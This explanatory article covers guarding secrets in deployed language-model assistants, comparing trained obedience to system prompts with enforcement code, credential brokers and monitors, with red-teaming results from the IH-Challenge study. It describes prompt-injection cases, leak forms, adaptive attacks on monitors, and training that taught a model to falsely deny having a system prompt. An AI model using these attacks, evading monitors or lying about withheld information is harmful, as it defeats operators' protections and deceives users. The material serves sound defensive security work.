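# Protecting secrets in deployed language-model assistants: trained obedience to system prompts and enforcement in code

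## What an assistant has to keep secret, and the two ways to guard it

A language-model assistant is a program that sends users' messages to a large language model and shows them its replies. Companies use these assistants to answer customers, search internal files and operate other software. This work often gives an assistant access to secrets, meaning information that a given user has no right to learn. Typical secrets include access tokens, internal rules, other people's records and the system prompt, which is text a developer places before the conversation to set the assistant's task and rules. Users do not normally see the system prompt.

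Developers guard secrets in two ways. They can rely on a model trained to follow the system prompt, including any instruction not to disclose something. They can also put ordinary software around the model to check its inputs and outputs. Training makes leaks rarer but doesn't rule any out, while software can block a leak completely if a program can recognise it.

Public concern goes back to February 2023, when Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's new Bing Chat to print its hidden system prompt, which Microsoft then confirmed was genuine, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack [Updated]* (2023). The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted a line of that prompt that told the assistant to decline requests for its rules because they were confidential.

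### A shop's support assistant

An online shop runs an assistant that answers questions about orders and issues refunds. The assistant holds a 32-character token for the refund service, a separate program that pays customers back. The service accepts any request that carries the token, so anyone who copies the token can order refunds without going through the assistant. The assistant also has a rule to grant refunds up to £200 without question, and the shop would lose money if that became common knowledge. The assistant can look up order records too, each of which contains a customer's address.

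The developer has written the token and the rule into the system prompt, although OWASP, a software security non-profit, warns against keeping credentials there (*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*). The example closely resembles a working demonstration in Saboo and Dong's *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (2026), a support agent that reads a customer's request, works out the refund and writes it to a database.

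### How a request reaches the model

When a customer asks where her parcel is, the shop's software gives the model the system prompt, then any earlier messages, then the question. The model may respond with a request to look up the order. The software then runs the lookup and adds the result to the end of the input, and the model continues from there. If the assistant can also search help pages or product reviews, the software adds the retrieved text in the same way.

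OpenAI documents this joining in its format guide for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. Software wraps each message in special markers that show where it begins and ends and which role it has (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). OpenAI reserves the system role for details such as the date and the model's identity, and the developer role holds what most people call the system prompt. A library then converts the whole conversation into a single list of numbers, each standing for a fragment of text, which the model extends piece by piece. When the customer writes again, the software resends the conversation with the new message at the end. The refund token is therefore part of the model's input for every reply, including one about a parcel.

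The role markers do not isolate one part of the input from another. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) points out that the markers are themselves "just text", and that nothing guarantees the system prompt priority over a command elsewhere in the input. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the model with a database. A database engine can keep a query separate from its data, so that the data never runs as an instruction, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Microsoft (2025) makes the same point from the designer's side, explaining that any text is included in the input because it may influence the output. A line in a product review can thus change what the assistant tells a customer about refunds, even if the shop did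 not intend it.

### Four kinds of secret

The refund token is a short fixed string. It has one exact form, and a program can search for it.

The system prompt is long, perhaps several pages. Even a partial leak can matter, because a single paragraph may reveal the part the shop cares about, and a lightly reworded copy still reveals the content. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) notes that some companies treat the prompt as intellectual property and that knowing it can help an attacker with other attacks.

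The £200 rule is a fact, so a reply could reveal it in many different wordings, such as by giving the sum, describing a threshold, or explaining the policy in French. OWASP gives a similar example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt states the daily transaction limit and the maximum loan. OWASP also lists filtering criteria and the permissions of different user roles among the things that prompts reveal.

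A customer's address is a record that only some users may see, so whether a reply leaks it depends on who is logged in as well as on the reply's text. A guard for records has to check the user's identity, but a guard for the refund token doesn't.

Some material is hard to classify. Evertz and colleagues note that almost everyone counts passwords and encryption keys as sensitive, whereas a PDF file may or may not contain someone's bank or health details. They conclude that strict rules are difficult to apply and that users may have to set their own data-protection policies. Somebody must therefore decide what the secrets are before a developer can guard them.

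### Who tries to learn them

A curious user asks the assistant about its instructions once or twice and gives up when refused. A persistent user has something to gain, such as refunds, and comes back many times, changing approach after each reply. An outsider plants text in a document that the assistant will read while serving somebody else, without ever talking to the assistant himself. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV that a recruiter's system will score. In the shop, an outsider could hide them in a product review or a note attached to an order.

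Prompt injection is text from a user or an outside document meant to make the model act against its developer's instructions. Wallace and colleagues call it direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in third-party content. An attacker who uses indirect injection also needs a way to get the data out, because the model's reply appears on the user's screen and not his own. Microsoft lists several ways, including links and tools that can write to public places. The user may be entitled to see the data. If a customer's own address appears in her chat, for example, it leaks only when it is sent on to someone else.

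### Three forms of leak

A leak is verbatim when the secret appears as written, altered when it appears in changed form (paraphrased, translated, encoded), and inferred when someone can work it out from replies that never contain it. Applied to the shop, the three forms look like this:

| | Refund token | £200 rule | Customer's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verbatim** | All 32 characters appear in order | The sentence from the system prompt appears | A stranger receives the address as stored |
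| **Altered** | The characters appear encoded or spaced apart | The reply gives the rule in other words or another language | House number, street and town turn up scattered through a paragraph |
| **Inferred** | Several replies together narrow down the characters | A £190 refund succeeds at once and a £210 one goes to staff | The reply names the collection point nearest to the customer's home |

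Altered leaks are hard to filter, and Evertz and colleagues warn that they are also difficult to trace afterwards, because models can work sensitive data into ordinary prose with a different structure. Inferred leaks are even harder to prevent. OWASP judges that an attacker who sends messages and watches the results will almost certainly discover many of the restrictions in a system prompt, even if its exact wording never comes out. The refund rule is an extreme case. The shop cannot apply it without letting customers observe it, so inspecting replies cannot hide a threshold that customers can find by asking for refunds.

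### The two guards, and the monitor between them

Trained deference is a model's learned tendency to follow the system prompt when a user's request or text in a document conflicts with it. Model makers build it around an instruction hierarchy, which ranks authority from system to developer to user to tool output. Wallace and colleagues taught a model this hierarchy by training it on examples of conflicting instructions. In the shop, the developer relies on trained deference when the system prompt contains the line "do not reveal the refund token".

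Enforcement code is software outside the model that controls what the model can receive, send or do, even if someone has manipulated the model. For example, an output filter inspects a reply before release and can block or edit it. Other code can let the assistant fetch only the logged-in customer's orders. Information-flow control is more ambitious. Developers label data by sensitivity, and code blocks labelled data from being sent to places not cleared for it.

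A model-based monitor is a second language model or a classifier that judges the assistant's replies, and it shares features with both guards. It runs outside the assistant, as enforcement code does, and a developer can require its approval before a reply is sent. But it is also learned, like trained deference, so it can make mistakes. Because it can respond to meaning, it has some chance of catching the £200 rule in French, which a search for a fixed sentence would miss.

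Developers can use these guards together. Díaz and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, recommend combining deterministic controls with defences that depend on a model's reasoning. David C, however, advises designers to concentrate on safeguards that contain no language model.

### "This is unlikely" and "no released reply contains this string"

Microsoft separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely but may miss some instances, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail even if parts of the system behave randomly. It counts both system prompts and its own trained classifier for screening incoming text as probabilistic. A monitor that judges outgoing replies is also probabilistic, because it too may miss some instances.

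The deterministic claim for the shop's token, *s*, is that if a filter searches every reply for *s* and withholds any reply that contains it, then no released reply contains *s* as a substring. This holds for every attacker, including one who has persuaded the model to cooperate completely. But the claim covers only the exact string, so the filter could still release a reply that gives the token's 32 characters in reverse order.

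A guarantee can hold every time and still be nearly worthless. The gateway in Saboo and Dong's demonstration always blocks messages that contain any of a handful of phrases typical of attacks, but David C cautions against this kind of list because attackers can reword a request in endless ways. Blocking the phrases therefore doesn't ensure that the gateway stops the attacks the developer is worried about. The gateway also blocks text containing certain known markers of payment keys, and that check comes much closer to achieving its purpose.

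Trained deference supports a broader but weaker claim. It may prevent a paraphrase or a translation as well as an exact copy, since the model's training concerns what a request is asking for. But its reliability is measured as a rate, which applies only to the attacks tested. Evertz and colleagues connected two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to a mailbox and a file store that held a secret number. A user then asked for a summary of an email in which an attacker had planted instructions. With no protective wording in the system prompt, both versions sent the number to the attacker in 99% of 100 trials. When the researchers added an instruction not to share confidential data, the rate fell to 34% for the smaller version and 21% for the larger. With attacks designed to get round that instruction, the rates rose to 97% and 94%. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and these percentages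 do not apply to current models. Still, a developer who stopped testing after the second measurement would have believed that the instruction removed most of the risk.

This is why testers distinguish a static test, which runs a fixed list of attacks, from an adaptive test, in which the attacker changes approach after seeing each reply. Even if the per-attempt rate, the share of single attacks that succeed, is low, the chance of success over many attempts can be high. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a per-attempt rate of 1%, a user who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting the token. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from refusals may do better than the formula predicts.

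Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they exist but concedes that they may not exist for every case. For instance, detecting an indirect injection with certainty remains an open research problem.

### Three requirements for enforcement code

The claim about the string *s* holds only if the filter sees every reply and works correctly. Security researchers worked out the conditions for this long before language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, dealt with computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The threat it considered was a malicious user with legitimate access, which is also the position of the shop's persistent customer. The report builds on the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach data, programs or devices against a list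 of what that user may do. You can draw the list as a table, with a row for each user and a column for each thing to protect. In the shop's table, each customer may read her own order record but not the token.

Anderson set three requirements for such a mechanism:

- **It must always be invoked.** If some programs can run without the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards. For the shop, a filter on the chat window is not enough if the assistant also sends email, or if the page displays the model's working notes. gpt-oss writes such notes to a separate channel, which OpenAI tells developers not to show to users.
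- **It must be tamper-proof.** Otherwise an attacker can disable the check and then do as he likes. Neither customers nor the model should be able to change the filter's settings or its list of protected strings.
- **It must be small enough to verify.** Analysts have to be able to examine and test it completely, or nobody knows whether it works in all cases.

Commercial systems of the time failed. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check turned off. Treating the operating system itself as the protection mechanism meant vouching for 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

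A language model used as the enforcement mechanism does worse than the Honeywell system. The model is hardly tamper-proof, because the attacker's text enters the same component that makes the decision. The models that Evertz and colleagues tested have between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and nobody can check a model of that size case by case. A model-based monitor has the same two defects, even when the developer makes sure that every reply passes through it. By contrast, a search for one 32-character string takes a few lines of code, which a competent reviewer can read in full.

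When a system is too large to verify, developers can only test it by attacking it. The teams that the military hired to break into its computers had succeeded in every case Anderson knew of. He argued that even if a team had failed, the system's security would have remained unknown, because the result depends on the team's skill.

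## Deciding what the model should be given at all

A model cannot copy out text that it never receives, so a developer should first find out how much of the secret material the model can do without. That means listing every secret and asking whether the model has to read it or only needs something done with it. For the shop, the list looks like this:

| Secret | What the assistant uses it for | Does the model have to read it? |
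|---|---|---|
| **Refund token** | Showing the refund service that a request comes from the shop | No |
| **Customer's address** | Telling a customer where her parcel is going | Yes, but only in her own conversation |
| **£200 rule** | Deciding which refunds go to staff | Only if the model makes the decision |
| **System prompt** | Setting the model's task and rules | Yes |

### What OWASP advises

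OWASP includes system prompt leakage (LLM07) in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control. Making the prompt harder to extract doesn't correct the design mistakes that a leak can expose. If a password leaks with the prompt, the mistake was storing it there. If the leak also exposes a list of what each user may do, the mistake was letting the model decide on permissions instead of leaving that to the application's login and authorisation checks.

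OWASP wants these checks to run in a "deterministic, auditable manner", which it believes language models cannot currently do. It also recommends splitting work that needs different levels of access among several agents (assistants that carry out tasks by operating other software), each with only the access it needs. The shop could run separate assistants for customers and staff, so that the customers' assistant has no staff tools that anyone could misuse.

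OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list on 3 August. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the new edition renames the entry to "hidden context exposure" and widens it to cover any part of the model's input that users don't normally see but an attacker could read back. The security vendor SecureFlag counts retrieved documents and tool descriptions as hidden context, and advises designers to assume that attackers can discover it. A developer's list of secrets should therefore cover everything the software adds to the conversation. For example, a tool description that mentions the £200 limit exposes the rule just as the system prompt does.

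### Requesting an action without holding the credential

The refund token is the easiest secret to remove, because the model never needs to know its characters. A separate program, often called a credential broker, can hold the token and use it on the model's behalf. In the shop, a refund would go like this:

1. A customer asks for her money back on a broken lamp. The model responds with a request to refund £35 on a particular order. The request contains neither a token nor a customer number.
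2. The shop's software adds the customer's identity, which it takes from her login.
3. The broker checks that the order is hers, that she paid at least £35 for it and that nobody has refunded it already.
4. If the checks pass, the broker fetches the token from a store that the model cannot reach, attaches it to the request and sends the request to the refund service.
5. The broker reads the service's response and passes only the outcome to the model, such as "refunded £35".

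The customer's identity must not come from the model. If it did, a user would gain another customer's rights by persuading the model to write that customer's number.

Model providers now offer this arrangement as a product. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted it for a service that hosts customers' agents. These agents write code and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment. In the original design, the sandbox also held access tokens, so an attacker could use a prompt injection to get Claude to read them, then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered limiting what each token allowed, but any such limit relies on an assumption about what the model can't do with a restricted token, and models keep getting more capable. Anthropic instead moved the tokens to a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls an external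 tool, a proxy (a program that relays requests) identifies the session, fetches the matching credential and makes the call.

For code repositories, Anthropic uses the token while setting up the sandbox, so Claude can later upload and download code without handling the token. A developer who copies this approach should check that the setup leaves no readable copy of the token in a configuration file.

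OpenAI gives code in its sandbox a placeholder instead of the credential. When the code sends a request, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real secret, but only if the destination exactly matches a host name on a list. Printing the placeholder therefore doesn't reveal the secret. The method fails when a program has to calculate with the secret, for example to sign a request. In those cases, OpenAI tells developers to keep the credential in their own application and let the model call a function that performs the operation.

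A vault's security still depends on the developer's code. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a system in which each end user has a vault, and the API never returns the secrets stored in it. However, anyone with a key to the developer's workspace can attach any vault in that workspace to a new session. The developer has to protect that key and make sure the application attaches the right vault, because attaching the wrong one would give one customer another's access even if the model behaved perfectly.

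### Checking permission before retrieving a record

If a customer asks where her parcel is going, the model has to read her address to answer. So the developer can't keep addresses away from the model altogether, but can control which ones enter each conversation.

Suppose the model can look up any order by its number, and the system prompt tells it to look up only the customer's own. Anyone who persuades the model to ignore that instruction can then get other customers' addresses. OWASP warns against leaving this kind of check to the model. In a safer design, the database query must match both an order number, which the model supplies, and a customer number, which the shop's software takes from the login. A request for another customer's order then returns nothing, whatever led the model to make it. The software should give the same response when an order doesn't exist, because otherwise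 a customer could find out which order numbers are in use.

The code can also leave out fields that the task doesn't require. To answer a question about when a parcel will arrive, the model needs a date and perhaps a delivery status. If the lookup returns only those, the delivery address stays out of most conversations, including those in which an outsider has planted instructions in a product review.

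Searching documents takes more care. Search software usually works from an index, a prepared copy of the documents, which has to record who may open each one. The code must drop passages the user may not read before it sends any text to the model, because telling the model to ignore them would still leave them in its input. The index also has to be updated when permissions change, or an employee who lost access to a file yesterday could still get its contents from the assistant today. Summaries and notes saved from earlier conversations need the same check, because a summary written for a manager may contain information that a clerk has no right to see.

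### What keeping a secret out guarantees

If the refund token *s* never appears in the model's input in any form, no attack can make the model repeat it from the conversation. This also prevents leaks in which the token is translated, reversed or scattered through a poem, which an output filter that searches for the exact string would miss.

The model could still produce the token by chance, but a token of 32 random letters and digits has about 2 × 10<sup>57</sup> possible values. The guarantee is much weaker for a secret that is easy to guess, such as a round number of pounds. It also assumes that the token was not in the model's training data, so a developer who trains a model further on old support chats should first search those chats for credentials.

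The main condition is that nothing brings the secret back into the conversation. There are several ways this can happen:

- **Error messages.** When a request fails, some software prints the whole request, including the token attached to it.
- **Logs.** An assistant that helps staff investigate faults may read log files in which other programs have recorded credentials. OpenAI tells developers to keep secret values out of logs as well as prompts.
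- **Files.** Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists common files that contain passwords or keys, and points out that an agent with read-only access to a folder of code can still read them.
- **Tool results.** A service may repeat part of a request in its response.

An example in OpenAI's *Shell*, a guide to a tool that lets models run commands, shows how easily a tool result could reveal a secret to the model. The model uses a placeholder to send a dummy secret to httpbin, a public testing service, and then describes what it sees. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the secret's actual value in one of the request's headers, and the part of httpbin used in the example returns the headers it receives. OpenAI states that raw secret values never appear in text visible to the model. For that to hold here, something must also remove the value from the response. A developer can test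 this with a worthless credential before trusting the system with a real one.

Because the software resends earlier messages, a token that enters the input once stays there until the conversation ends. The developer can guard against this by searching everything for *s* before it goes to the model. An exact search misses encoded copies, though, and one common login scheme for web services encodes the username and password it sends. It is safer for the broker to build its own short result, as in the last step of the lamp refund, than to try to clean a service's response and pass it on.

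### Misusing an action the assistant is allowed to take

A model without the token can still request refunds, because the broker attaches the token to its requests. A dishonest customer therefore doesn't need the token if he can persuade the model to request a refund he isn't owed.

The refund service accepts any request that carries the token. A proxy that attached the token to whatever the model sent would keep it secret, but an attacker who persuaded the model could still get refunds of any size. The host list in OpenAI's vault has the same limitation, since it controls where a credential can be sent but not what the request does. The shop needs a narrower tool, with a broker that refunds one order at a time, never pays more than the customer spent, and sends the money only to the card she used. These limits don't stop every undeserved refund, but they cap how much a successful attacker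 can take.

Checking the signed-in user's rights does not help when an outsider causes the request. Suppose the assistant can also cancel orders, and an instruction hidden in a product review leads the model to cancel the order of the customer it is serving. She is allowed to cancel her order, so the check passes even though she never asked for it. The shop's software can confirm what she wants by showing her the order and waiting for her to press a button that the model cannot press. Permitted actions, such as sending an email, can also carry data out of the system, and this needs separate controls.

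OWASP calls the wider problem "excessive agency", which means giving a model more freedom to act than is safe. This risk ranked sixth in OWASP's 2025 list and ranks third in the new edition, where hidden context exposure is eighth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgement and the data from thousands of real incidents used for this edition agree most clearly on excessive agency. He advises companies to limit what a fooled agent can reach before it acts. The shop's developer should therefore spend at least as much effort on the broker's checks as on hiding the token.

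### Secrets the model has to read

Some secrets have to stay in the model's input because the model can't do its work without them. The clearest example is the system prompt itself. Anthropic's *Reducing prompt leaks*, an older help page, says that nothing makes a prompt completely leak-proof. It also says that instructions meant to prevent leaks can make the model worse at its main task, and recommends them only where absolutely necessary.

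A developer can also publish the prompt instead of keeping it secret. Anthropic began publishing the prompts of its chat applications in August 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*), and its *Release Notes* still direct readers to the default prompts for Claude's web and mobile apps. The AI company xAI publishes the prompts for its Grok assistant, and Willison quotes its explanation that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found no such openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta as of November 2025.

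Published prompts can be incomplete or out of date. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's published text leaves out the descriptions of some tools. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt containing a line that Willison could not find in the published history. He suggested that xAI publish each new prompt automatically.

A company that sells access to its own model gives away little by publishing its system prompt, but a small firm whose product is mostly a carefully written prompt may lose its advantage. Even a firm that keeps its prompt private can ask what harm publishing it would do. If publishing would expose a credential or another person's data, the firm should remove that material from the prompt.

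Other secrets are hard to remove because the model has to reason with them. An assistant that haggles over a price bargains better if it has the lowest price the seller will accept. The developer could keep that figure in code and have the model submit each offer for a yes or no. The model then couldn't reveal the figure directly, but it would have little basis for deciding when to hold firm, and a buyer could still work out the figure from the answers. If offers aren't binding, nine are enough to find a minimum anywhere in a £500 range to the nearest pound, because each answer can halve the remaining range. Code can make this harder by limiting the number of offers or making accepted offers binding.

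A tutoring assistant has a similar difficulty. If an exercise has a single correct answer, a program can compare the pupil's attempt with it and tell the model only whether they match. But the model usually needs the solution to explain where the pupil's working went wrong. Withholding the solution may also achieve little, because a capable model can solve most school exercises itself and could then reveal the answer.

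The shop can remove the £200 rule from the prompt if it lets code decide on refunds. The model would pass on the customer's request, and the broker would compare the amount with £200 and report only that the refund had gone through or that a member of staff would look at it. Nobody could then get the model to reveal the rule, although customers could still infer it from the outcomes. If the shop wants the model to use its own judgement, for example by treating a loyal customer with a damaged parcel more generously, the rule may need to stay in the prompt. The shop would then have to rely on the model's training and on checks of its replies to keep the rule secret.

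## How models are trained to keep a system prompt's rules, and how well they do

A secret that has to stay in the system prompt, such as the £200 rule, depends first on the model's trained obedience to that prompt. OpenAI has published methods for strengthening this obedience since 2024, and in the company's own tests its newest models resist almost every direct attempt to override a system prompt. But attackers who can try repeatedly succeed more often than those results suggest.

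### Training on examples of agreement and conflict

Wallace and colleagues had to teach a model to resist some of a user's instructions while still following the rest. A shop's AI assistant would be useless if it refused harmless requests, such as a customer's request to answer in Spanish.

For instructions that agree with the system prompt, the researchers split a request with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different ranks of the hierarchy. They trained the model to reply as if the whole request had been in the system prompt. For instructions that conflict with the system prompt, they trained it to reply as if it had never seen them, or to refuse when it had no other way to proceed.

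Some training examples taught the model to refuse requests to repeat the system prompt but to answer ordinary questions about it, such as whether the assistant had a browser. The training data included no attempts to extract passwords, because the researchers wanted to test whether the training also worked against an attack it had not covered.

The training helped to an extent. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, on these examples and compared it with a version trained without them. Defence against prompt extraction improved by 63%, and robustness against kinds of attack left out of the training rose by up to 34%. However, the model trained on the examples was worse at answering harmless questions about its prompt, and the researchers thought powerful attacks would probably still succeed against it. Their extraction test counted a leak only when a reply contained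 more than half of the prompt's individual words, so it would have missed most translations.

### Which instructions count

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini, a later OpenAI model, against an attacker that adapts to it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

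They began by defining when an instruction counts. Start with every possible reply and go down the ranks, from system to developer to user to tool output. At each rank, keep only the replies that satisfy its instructions. If that would leave no replies at all, ignore those instructions and keep the set as it was. In symbols, let *B*<sub>0</sub> be the set of all possible replies and *C*<sub>*i*</sub> the set that the *i*-th role's instructions allow. Then:

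- *B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>*i*</sub>, if at least one reply belongs to both sets
- *B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, otherwise

In the shop example, the instruction "do not reveal the refund token" rules out every reply that contains the token. If a customer then asks for an answer in French, the model should follow her instruction, because many French replies are still allowed. If she asks for the token, the model should disregard the request, because no allowed reply can satisfy it.

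The rule protects information only if a higher-ranked instruction forbids revealing it. If the shop's prompt contains the token but doesn't tell the model to keep it secret, replies containing the token are still allowed, and a customer's request for it still applies. A developer who relies on trained deference therefore has to state what is confidential.

It is less clear how a model should handle a request that only partly conflicts with the system prompt. The formula treats each role's instructions as a block, so a customer who asked for both the token and a reply in French would get neither. The paper's explanation in words is more sensible, because under it the model ignores only the instructions that conflict.

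### Training against an attacker that adapts

Each training task begins as a skeleton, which an attacker model completes:

1. A language model writes a high-ranked instruction, leaves a gap for a lower-ranked message, and writes a short Python program, the grader, that checks whether a reply obeys the instruction. It also writes sample replies that should pass or fail. The researchers discard any task whose grader sorts the samples wrongly, then review the rest by hand.
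2. The attacker, a model without safety guardrails, reads the instruction and writes a message for the gap.
3. A tool sends the message to the current version of the model in training and reports whether the reply passed. The attacker revises its message and tries again until it stops or uses up its allowance.
4. The model in training writes several replies to the attacker's final message. The grader scores each one, and the training step makes passing replies more likely.

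The attacker never changes, but its attacks get harder because it tests them on a model that keeps improving. The researchers also mix in ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, so that the model doesn't lose other skills.

Language models, which could have done the grading, make mistakes as judges. Guo and colleagues give an example where the system prompt allowed only three lower-case labels and the attacker asked for a capital letter. The model correctly answered "positive", but the judge marked the attack as successful. A model trained on such judgments may learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of following the hierarchy.

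The Python grader is a deterministic check, like a filter that searches replies for a fixed string, but it runs only during training. Training with it makes replies that contain a guarded PIN rarer, while a filter that ran the same code on the deployed model's replies would stop all of them.

Grading by program also limits what the tasks can teach directly. In one published task, the model guards a four-digit PIN and the attacker wins only if those exact digits appear in order, so a reply that spelled out the digits as words would pass. The £200 rule has no fixed form that a short program could check for, so a model can learn to protect facts like that only by generalising from simpler tasks.

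Most of the 19 types of task have nothing to do with secrets. Judging by their names, five concern a password, a PIN or the system prompt. Others tell the model to write in a particular data format, avoid emoji or include a certain word. The researchers kept the instructions simple so that a failure would mean the model had obeyed the wrong instruction, not that the task was too hard.

A model could do well on the secret-keeping tasks by refusing whenever a password came up. Other tasks therefore count a refusal as a failure. In these tasks, the attacker rewrites a harmless request to look forbidden. In one, the prompt includes a password and a statement that it isn't confidential. In another, the model guards a real PIN while the user wants a made-up one for testing.

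### Declining to answer and denying

A model told not to reveal a PIN can obey by giving a false PIN or claiming that there isn't one. A grader that only checks for the real digits would pass both replies, so this training doesn't by itself teach a model to be honest about what it is withholding.

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues even trained for a kind of denial, producing some of their target answers by prompting a model to act as if it couldn't see the system prompt. In one example, a user asks what the first message of the chat contains, and the target answer says that the user's own message is the first, which is false in any chat that has a system prompt.

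OpenAI now describes refusal as the right response when, for example, a user asks the model to break a safety policy in the system message. This example comes from *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the IH-Challenge work. The summary refers readers to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, for the principles behind the ranking of instructions.

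Telling customers that the shop's refund limits are confidential lets them know that limits exist, while telling them there are none may lead someone to buy an expensive lamp. In the prompt, a developer can instruct the model to keep the rule confidential and never to deny having it. The feasible-set definition then excludes false denials from the allowed replies too.

### What the training changed

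Guo and colleagues call the trained model GPT-5-Mini-R. Averaged over 16 tests, its robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The individual results vary a lot (higher is better throughout):

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| **Gandalf**, a static password test | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **TensorTrust**, attacks from an online game | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| **Tutor Jailbreak**, withholding the answer to a maths question | 0.96 | 0.99 |
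| **System prompt against user**, conflicts written by human testers | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| **System against developer**, conflicts written by human testers | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| **Planted instructions**, OpenAI's own static test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| **CyberSecEval 2**, a public test of conflicts and planted instructions | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| **Avoiding needless refusals**, IH-Challenge tasks | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| **Avoiding needless refusals**, TensorTrust tasks | 0.91 | 0.90 |
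| **Win rate in ordinary chat** against an older model, o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| **User preference score** | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The static password test could show almost no improvement, because the original model already passed 99% of it. On TensorTrust, failures fell from 14% to 6%. A developer who relied on the password test alone would have concluded that the training made no difference to how well the model kept secrets.

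The Tutor Jailbreak test comes closest to the problem of the £200 rule. The prompt contains the answer to a question, the user tries to get it, and the model may give hints but not the answer. Failures fell from 4% to 1%. This is some evidence that training on exact strings also helps protect secrets that a reply could express in many ways, although tests like this one often use a language model as grader, which has the weaknesses already described.

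The training hardly changed the model's scores on science and mathematics questions, but the model won fewer comparisons in ordinary chat and its replies scored lower on user preference. OpenAI calls these regressions slight, but they might matter more to a shop whose assistant spends nearly all its time answering honest questions about parcels.

Guo and colleagues then repeated the training without the tasks that punish needless refusal. Average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. The second model would have ranked higher on resistance to attacks alone, even though it was much worse to use.

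### How much authority the system prompt really has

Role markers label each message but don't enforce the ranking, so model makers train models to follow it. A developer can instead write the ranking into the prompt, along with a request for confidentiality. Wallace and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that training on their examples worked far better, though also including the ranking in the trained model's prompt sometimes helped a little more.

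The choice of role still made a difference for GPT-5-Mini, a 2025 model. On TensorTrust, it resisted 86% of attacks when the rules were in the system message but only 76% when they were in the developer message. After the training, these figures rose to 94% and 91%. The shop's instructions go in the developer role, so the relevant figures are 76% before the training and 91% after.

Guo and colleagues also ran two tests that Mu and colleagues created for *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025). On the handwritten cases in RealGuardrails, GPT-5-Mini followed the system prompt 82% of the time before it was trained to do so and 89% after, so the trained model still broke the system prompt's rules in about one in nine cases. Its score rose from 88% to 95% on the RealGuardrails cases with distractors, and from 92% to 96% on System IFEval.

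The training did not improve the score for conflicts between system and developer instructions, which stayed at 0.86. This matters less to the shop, which writes only one of the two, but it suggests that the model had not learned a general principle that it applied equally at every rank. Wu and colleagues (2024) instead proposed changing the model's design by adding a learned signal of the role to each piece of text, so that the model doesn't have to infer the role from markers at the start and end of a message.

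System prompts can still affect how current models behave. Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat application further improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests. The failure rates above come from GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small model from 2025, so they don't apply to the models of late 2026.

### What paid attackers achieved

Guo and colleagues also hired 127 remote workers in the United States to attack the models in an adaptive test. Each worker received ten assignments, each pairing one of three systems with one of the 19 types of task. For each pairing, the researchers set aside $30 per assigned worker, usually $510 in total, and divided the money among the workers who succeeded. Hard tasks therefore paid more per winner, and workers had a reason not to share their methods.

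The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. The third system added a monitor, a second copy of GPT-5-Mini-R that read the conversation and checked whether the reply broke the hierarchy. If the monitor flagged the reply, the attack counted as a failure. The workers succeeded on 7.1% of tasks against this system.

These percentages measure how often people could break a system-prompt rule of any kind across all 19 types of task, so getting the model to use a forbidden emoji counts the same as extracting a PIN. The rate for secrets alone could be higher or lower.

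The fall from 36.2% to 11.7% is large enough to be convincing. The monitor's contribution is less certain, since 11.7% and 7.1% correspond to about 31 successes in 265 tasks and 19 in 268. If the monitor had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time by chance. The workers also made fewer attempts against the monitored system, an average of 43 per task instead of 52, which may explain part of the difference. The trial included only attacks, so it did not measure how often the monitor would block legitimate replies.

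An experiment with an automated attacker gives stronger evidence that the monitor helps. The researchers kept GPT-5-Mini-R fixed and trained another model to break it, reversing the rewards so that the attacker scored whenever the grader found a violation. The attacker rarely succeeded at first but improved steadily during training. With the monitor in place, the attacker's success rate was lower on all three groups of tasks.

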